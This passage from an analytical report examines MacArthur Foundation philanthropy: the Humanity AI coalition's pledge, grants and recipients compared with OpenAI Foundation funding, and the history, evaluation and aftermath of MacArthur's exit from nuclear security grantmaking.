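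The coalition is not a separate legal entity. Its fiscal sponsor, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, is an established charity that houses the coalition, handles its money and employs its staff. Beth Goldberg became the first executive director in July 2026, nine months after the launch. According to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026), Goldberg had led research and development for eight years at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free and open-source technology. Goldberg also worked with residents and elected officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, to design a large digital town hall that used AI.

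A member can contribute towards the $500 million by making aligned grants, which it chooses and pays for from its own budget, or by giving to the pooled fund, from which the coalition makes grants jointly. The table lists MacArthur's aligned grants and all grants announced from the pooled fund.

| Announcement | Sum | Share of the $500 million | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur's aligned grants | $10 million | 2.0% | 8 organisations |
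| Pooled grants, May 2026 | $8 million | 1.6% | 12 organisations |
| Pooled open call, September 2026 | $10 million | 2.0% | Applicants to the call |
| Total | $28 million | 5.6% | |

The pool accounts for $18 million, or 3.6 percent, of the pledge. The open call is easy to count twice because the coalition included it in the $18 million it announced in May and announced it again in September.

One of the five years had passed by October 2026, when an even pace would have brought spending to $100 million. The other nine members may well have made up much of the difference with aligned grants, but outsiders will have trouble checking. The Ford Foundation, for example, approved $800,000 for TechEquity in October 2025 (*General support and Core support for TechEquity's labor initiative*) and $367,500 for AI Now, a policy research institute, a month later (*General support for research on diagnosing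 the harms*). Both grants fall within Humanity AI's subjects and date from around its launch, but Ford doesn't label either as an aligned grant, so it's unclear whether they count towards the pledge.

It is also unclear how much of the $500 million is new. The MacArthur Foundation describes it as "new investments", but members may have made some of the aligned grants anyway. For example, if a foundation already spending $8 million a year on AI pledges $50 million over five years, the coalition has added only $10 million. Working this out for Humanity AI would require each member's share of the pledge and its AI spending before October 2025, but the launch statements give only the total. MacArthur has been more open before. When it led a coalition that pledged more than $500 million for local news, its own share was public from early on. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing The New York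 Times, put that share at $150 million.

### Who received it

MacArthur's $10 million went to eight organisations, according to the foundation. Three received $2 million each: AI Now for work on national security and AI, the Brookings Institution for its programme on AI policy, and the London School of Economics for a global forum on AI and social science. Three more received $1 million each: New America for work on AI and geopolitics, including an international dialogue called the Shangri La Series; the Pulitzer Center for its network of journalists who report on AI; and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth for research on measuring AI's effects on the economy and workers. Data & Society received $500,000 to encourage public discussion of AI, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 to build AI infrastructure for civil society.

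MacArthur's current strategy centres on evaluating and auditing AI systems, but none of the eight grant descriptions mentions either. Several grants fit other parts of the strategy, such as journalism on AI's effects and the exploratory work on national security. The one-line descriptions may leave out a lot, and the programme makes other grants. On this evidence, though, MacArthur's first contribution to Humanity AI went mostly to policy research, meetings and public debate, with little for the testing that MacArthur calls essential in its strategy.

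The first pooled grants were more varied. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. They include the Center for Democracy and Technology, which lobbies on civil liberties; the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with community researchers; and Student Defense, which is writing guidance for colleges that adopt AI. The remaining $3 million is for AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society on how communities can influence AI's development. It will start with gatherings in public libraries, organised with the Digital Public Library of America, which is presumably the twelfth recipient.

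AI Now received a combined $2.5 million from the pool and MacArthur's aligned grants, and the Pulitzer Center received $1.5 million from the same two sources. Data & Society received $500,000 from MacArthur and leads AI Civics, a project the pool funds. The Partnership on AI and TechEquity, also pool grantees, had earlier grants from MacArthur. In total, $5 million of the pool's first $8 million went to organisations that MacArthur has also funded, or to a project that one of them leads.

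There is a decent case for this. The Ford Foundation says that each recipient had already shown it could shape the debate on AI, and a proven group can put money to use faster than a new one. Having several funders also protects a group against the loss of any one of them. But ten foundations that combine their money and judgement would ideally find some recipients that none of them would have found alone. Groups that depend on two or three members of the same coalition are also less protected than their donor lists suggest, because those members could change direction together.

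The open call may fund a wider range of organisations. Humanity AI (2026) invited applications until October 21 from US non-profits, including those that had never thought they had a role in AI. Projects had to focus on education, labour and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture, which left out democracy and security. Grants run from $75,000 to $1 million over up to three years, according to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), so the $10 million could support between ten and 133 projects.

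Applicants can propose rules for AI, such as standards for its use in a workplace, or build AI tools and datasets that a community controls. They can also oppose AI that people feel was imposed on them, such as workplace surveillance. Evaluations and audits are eligible if the affected community leads them. Projects that mainly teach people to use AI, promote particular tools or do research without community action are not eligible. If a project depends on AI models, Humanity AI prioritizes open-source and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

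### Beside OpenAI's money

While the coalition was taking applications, the OpenAI Foundation gave the $50 million it had promised for 2026 to 163 non-profits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., in a single round (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). That is nearly three times the total Humanity AI has announced from its pool. The average grant was about $307,000, compared with $500,000 for most of the pool's first grantees.

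The two funds support community groups for different purposes. The OpenAI Foundation pays them to explore how AI could help with their existing work. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance in California is testing AI tools to take on new clients and provide help in several languages. The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina uses AI for office work, and the OpenAI Foundation reports that the institute helped partner schools double their Medicaid revenue and triple the number of students who receive mental health services. It is unclear how much AI contributed, but these benefits are more tangible than what most of Humanity AI's grantees can offer so far.

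OpenAI's grantees may use any company's products, or none, but a fund set up to explore AI will tend to produce organisations that use it, which benefits the whole industry. Humanity AI will fund a group even if it concludes that it doesn't want the technology. According to Humanity AI, Goldberg has said that the coalition hopes to find a better future "with AI or without it". An industry-linked funder can't easily match that willingness to support groups that reject AI, which seems a stronger argument for the coalition than the size of its pledge.

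### AI Opportunity and Current AI

MacArthur's new Big Bet has moved slowly. The foundation advertised for a director of AI Opportunity when it launched Humanity AI in October 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity*, in February 2026 it was still searching, had only begun to develop a grant strategy and was not accepting unsolicited proposals. Its work on jobs and the economy will focus particularly on young people in Chicago. The foundation will also support AI that communities help develop and non-profits' use of AI.

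The Mediabistro job advertisement was for a director who would expand access to good jobs in Chicago and form partnerships with employers and educators. The post lasts five years, with a possible extension. The director would also fund examples of "responsible, equitable AI adoption", whereas Humanity AI's open call excludes projects that mainly promote adoption. MacArthur can reasonably support both, since young people in Chicago may need to use AI at work and also want a say in how their employers use it. It will have to decide which goal to put first when an employer's plan for AI would cut entry-level jobs.

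Focusing on one city should at least make results easier to measure. MacArthur could compare the jobs and pay of young people who took part with those of similar young people who did not, if it collects the data from the start.

MacArthur helped to launch Current AI, a $400 million foundation, in 2025. MacArthur says its technology programme's grants contribute to its commitments to both Current AI and Humanity AI, but it gives no figure for either commitment. If the same grant can count towards both, adding Current AI's $400 million to Humanity AI's $500 million could overstate the money available for public-interest AI.

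### Evidence of results

The MacArthur Foundation promises to publish evaluation findings as they become available, but its current account of the technology programme contains none. It is too early to expect results from Humanity AI's pooled grants, which are only months old, but the 2020 strategy has had time to produce some. Sears and Castleberry write that data showed the lack of a shared field in 2020 and that this "has changed significantly", though they still call the field fragile.

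MacArthur could test that belief by collecting the same data again and publishing both sets. Some of the change would have happened without its grants, because public interest in AI grew enormously over the same years. Comparing grantees with similar groups that MacArthur did not fund would help separate the effect of the grants from the effect of that growing interest. The comparison could cover how many groups survived, how many staff they kept and how often a regulator or court relied on their work.

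## The nuclear programme, the decision to leave it, and what followed

MacArthur began funding work on nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, when about 70,000 existed, most of them American or Soviet. The idea came from Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science. As Benedict, Platz and Schlater recount in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, a conversation the foundation published in November 2024, many young people had turned away from international security after the Vietnam War. That left the field with few newcomers and one dominant idea, deterrence, which holds that a country won't attack an enemy able to strike back with nuclear weapons. Wiesner wanted to fund graduate students and postdoctoral researchers because he expected them to ask established scholars "rude questions".

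The foundation set up a formal programme in 1984 under Ruth Adams, an academic and activist from the Pugwash Conferences, an international peace organisation. According to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, Adams, Wiesner and their advisers debated whether to concentrate on the weapons or on the wider causes of war, and chose to stay flexible. They funded journalists, activists, independent analysts and university centres, including a tiny one at Stanford that later became prominent. Over four decades the foundation made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth roughly $550 million.

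In the late 1980s, one MacArthur grant funded an experiment in monitoring weapons, in which American scientists and environmentalists took joint measurements aboard a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles. John Holdren, a MacArthur board member at the time and later President Obama's science adviser, called it a landmark and said, "I don't think anyone else would have funded it."

MacArthur's strongest claim to have changed events concerns the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the United States paid to dismantle former Soviet weapons. The foundation funded John Steinbruner, Janne Nolan, Ash Carter and William Perry to write about "cooperative security", the idea that rivals are safer when they solve shared problems than when they threaten each other. It also helped pay for meetings on international security for members of Congress. At one of these, its grantees discussed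 the idea with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Benedict, who directed MacArthur's programme from 1991 to 2005, dates that meeting to around 1992, which is probably a little late because Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar act in 1991.

The number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 to around 13,000. Benedict gives much of the credit to the people MacArthur funded, whereas John Tierney, executive director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, pointed Inside Philanthropy to the treaties and agreements reached since the Reagan administration. Governments signed those treaties and dismantled the weapons. A fair account would therefore credit MacArthur with having ideas and trained people ready when the Soviet Union collapsed, a result nobody could have set as a target in 1984.

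### A bet on uranium and plutonium

In December 2015 the board endorsed Nuclear Challenges, a Big Bet whose single goal was to end the production of weapons-usable material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and eliminate existing stocks. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, countries had cut their combined arsenals to nearly 16,000 weapons by 2015 but had not made similar cuts in the material, which could fuel tens of thousands more.

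*Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) sets out the programme's theory of change. Grants would pay for policy research, unofficial talks between countries, and training. These would give officials workable proposals and keep rival governments in contact, which would help to stabilise the "nuclear regime" by 2025. The regime is the set of treaties, national policies and habits that restrain nuclear weapons, with the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty at its centre. Once it was stable, governments could negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030, which would end production and eliminate the stocks. Each step depended on the one before, and the last two required decisions by national leaders over whom grantees had little influence.

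Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations under this strategy. Inside Philanthropy reported $130.2 million for the Big Bet, which evidently includes the later capstone. Grantees worked on US policy and relations with Russia, on Iran and North Korea, on tensions between countries with and without nuclear weapons, and on countries such as Japan and South Korea that hold nuclear material but have no weapons.

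The election of Donald Trump in 2016 upset the plan within a year. In 2017 the board endorsed putting more money into protecting the regime, but the foundation did not significantly change its methods or expected outcomes. For the next three years it spent more on keeping things from getting worse while still aiming for a worldwide agreement by 2030.

### What the evaluators found in 2020

ORS Impact, a Seattle consulting firm, had evaluated the programme for MacArthur since November 2017. For the 2020 report, it drew on interviews, surveys, group discussions and grant reports gathered between May 2019 and June 2020. Two other organisations scored legislation and analysed how members of Congress talked about nuclear weapons. The evaluators classed gains as palliative if they slowed a decline, stabilising if they maintained the existing situation, and transformative if they improved on it.

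The clearest successes were in individual countries. Gienapp and colleagues linked grantees' work to the closure of a plutonium fuel facility in South Carolina and to US research funding for submarines that run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. They also credited grantees with contributing to workable options for Japan's excess plutonium and to long-term storage plans in Finland. Two larger proposals, a treaty to stop producing the material and a Latin American moratorium on highly enriched uranium, never reached formal negotiations.

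Grantees had also kept communication open between hostile governments, which the evaluators classed as palliative. Meanwhile, the United States had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. The nuclear regime was "considerably weaker" than when the programme began. Neither the total number of nuclear weapons nor the number of countries holding them had risen, but the evaluators could not attribute this to MacArthur's grants.

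The evaluators concluded that there was no clear "line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 unless conditions improved and MacArthur changed its theory of change and its investments. The prospects for the 2030 agreement were worse. But they also listed openings for further work, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences, Japan's stated willingness to dispose of plutonium, and the risks of new reactor designs. They had tested one strategy, and their findings were compatible with a different nuclear strategy.

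### The decision and the case against it

*A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* (Kalionzes and Schlater) dates the decision to end nuclear grantmaking to the end of 2020. Accounts differ on when it was announced. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* (Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater) gives February 2021, and Inside Philanthropy reports an email to grantees that month. Tierney recalled hearing in late spring, and *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives June. February has the best support, though many people outside the field probably learned of the decision from a Politico article in July.

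MacArthur's official reason for leaving was that it could not see how to reach its goals in the time it had set. That is a sound reason to end a Big Bet, since a midway review would be pointless if the foundation carried on regardless of the result. MacArthur also published an evaluation that was critical of its own strategy. But the same argument is a weak reason to leave the whole field, because the main purpose of nuclear risk reduction is to prevent an event that is already unlikely in any given year.

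Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year and grantees reduce it to 0.9 percent. Over five years, the chance of avoiding war rises from 95.1 to 95.6 percent. No war is by far the most likely result either way, so an evaluator looking back on five peaceful years could not tell whether the grants had worked. But removing a tenth of the risk of nuclear war would be worth far more than $100 million.

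Michael Krepon, whose work at the Stimson Center MacArthur had long supported, made this argument in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*. "We measure success by what happens, not by what doesn't happen," he wrote, adding that in this field both matter equally. He regarded every year without a nuclear disaster as a success for grantmaking. That standard is too generous, since it would also credit a useless funder with every peaceful year. A funder needs intermediate signs, such as whether rival officials still talk or whether a government has secured a dangerous stockpile. ORS Impact had recorded such signs, but they counted for little under MacArthur's test because slowing a decline could not bring about an agreement by 2030.

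The Arms Control Association, a small research and advocacy group in Washington, asked in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* why, if the goal was out of reach, the board did not shift its money to nuclear work with a better chance of tangible results.

Valerie Chang, the managing director in charge of the programme, gave the foundation's reply in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Chang said that every Big Bet was going to end, and that evidence from grantees and experts had shown that neither MacArthur's investments nor conditions in the world offered a path to the goal. Chang also praised the grantees' record and hoped that other large funders would give the field the attention it deserved.

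These answers explain why the Big Bet ended, but they don't answer the association's question. MacArthur could have kept supporting a few nuclear organisations through Field Support. At $5 million a year, that would have cost about 1 percent of its original 2025 budget. Krepon blamed the decision on new leadership that had "grown tired" of the subject. Palfrey had arrived in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a grantmaker devoted to nuclear risks. The timing fits Krepon's account but doesn't prove the motive.

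Later events supported MacArthur's forecast more than its decision to leave the field. In February 2021, the same month as the email, Washington and Moscow extended New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. The evaluators had feared it would lapse. A year later Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. A stable regime by 2025 then looked far-fetched, as MacArthur had expected, but the nuclear danger that had drawn it to the field was growing. MacArthur kept to its plan and made its final grant decisions in June 2022, four months into the war.

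### The capstone

In its last years in the field, MacArthur funded a capstone of about $30 million, divided among four "pillars". ORS Impact again helped evaluate the results. Between December 2022 and July 2024, the evaluators held 62 interviews with 68 people. About half of the interviews were with grantees, and the rest were with outside experts and funders. The table gives the sums and ratings from the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). The rating scale ran from "no progress" through "some" and "mixed" to "good".

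| Pillar | Aim | Grants | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Innovate | Challenge deterrence theory | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Lead | Limit the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Preserve | Support the field's main organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

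The "good" rating for Preserve looks generous. Nearly half of its grantees had found some replacement money and most of the others had started looking, but most grantees doubted that they could carry on as before. The rating makes more sense as a judgement of MacArthur's own conduct, because grantees called its flexible, multi-year support invaluable.

Cultivate's deeper problem was that MacArthur was helping people into nuclear careers while withdrawing much of the money that paid for them. Cultivate's grantees had 63 policies and practices on diversity and inclusion, 33 of them begun during the capstone, and some newcomers had found jobs, published articles or spoken at events. But a few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor.

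After two years, the researchers under Innovate were still working on their studies of deterrence, and US policy had meanwhile moved towards building up the country's arsenal. Under Lead, grantees came to better understand the concerns of the nuclear-energy and nuclear-security communities, but the two communities still distrusted each other. Foundation staff concluded from the exit that a funder should plan the end of a programme in detail from the start and tell people about it clearly.

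The different counts of the capstone's grants can mostly be reconciled. The MacArthur Foundation first announced $21.3 million for 28 organisations, including $2.6 million in final grants to earlier grantees. It then announced 14 more grants worth over $6 million, for a total of 42, but its summary of the evaluation gives 52 "grants/investments". The evaluators list five Innovate grantees, two more than MacArthur had announced, and mention five other organisations that received grants later, which brings the total to 49. The remaining three may be second grants to organisations that MacArthur counted once. Harvard's Managing the Atom project, for example, received money under two pillars.

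### What the field lost

Before MacArthur's exit, private foundations gave about $47 million a year to nuclear work. Toma, a specialist in peace and security philanthropy, estimated that MacArthur gave roughly $15 million of that, or a third. Inside Philanthropy put MacArthur's giving at around $20 million a year, which would be about 40 percent. The full $47 million was less than 0.1 percent of the $63.4 billion that Toma estimated the US government spent each year.

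The loss was severe for small organisations. The Arms Control Association received $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its $1.6 million budget. Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*, wrote that his centre would lose $335,000 a year from a budget of about $1.2 million, and called the decision "misguided and short-sighted". Both groups published these figures in appeals for donations, so they had reason to stress the damage. By early 2024 Tierney was calmer, and told Inside Philanthropy that his centre was "very stable" and would adjust.

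Toma reported that scholars and practitioners had said the exit came at "the worst possible time", and predicted with very high confidence a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The capstone evaluators' account of newcomers leaving fits that prediction, but confirming it would require a count of nuclear specialists before and after the exit. Toma also saw an opportunity, because some funders keep favourite organisations barely alive for years and a shock might push weak groups to merge or close, freeing money for new ideas.

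Grantees objected far less to the way MacArthur left. Rachel Bronson, who then ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the exit disruptive but said the foundation "gave us three years to prepare, and we are grateful for that". Tierney had liked not having to reapply for money every year. Chang and colleagues describe one organisation that used its multi-year grant to get matching funds from a donor, and another that proposed to put its last award into a permanent endowment for a nuclear policy fellowship.

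### Who stepped in

In 2022 Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, a funder focused on existential risk, planned to give around $10 million a year to nuclear security. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had intended to supply about that much, but the fund collapsed with the exchange in November 2022. Without the new money, annual funding would fall from $47 million to about $32 million, based on Toma's figures.

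Longview stayed in the field on a smaller scale. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York, which has funded nuclear work since the 1980s, organised a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. According to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025), the members pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years. If the other pledges cover the same period, the consortium has about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give.

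Demand has far exceeded that. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and awarded $5.4 million, about 8 percent of the more than $68 million in proposals it considered promising, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Longview is raising money for its fund and has an interest in showing unmet need, but there would still be a gap if the proposals were judged much more strictly.

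In early 2026 Carnegie announced grants of $300,000 to $800,000 to each of 20 organisations. Eight of them were chosen through the consortium's call, so adding these grants to the $5.4 million would count some money twice. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder concerned with global catastrophes, also joined the consortium, which opened a second call in the spring. Carnegie now describes itself as the largest remaining philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It has given more than $160 million over four decades, less than a third of MacArthur's total.

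A full recovery may depend on what donors expect their grants to achieve. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* argues that investment in arms control is unlikely to grow unless funders adjust their expectations about impact or something else changes their incentives. The consortium's test is less demanding than MacArthur's was. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) requires applicants to show "a clear, plausible link" between their project and lower nuclear risk. A group that keeps American and Russian officials talking could pass that test even if a plutonium treaty is unlikely any time soon.
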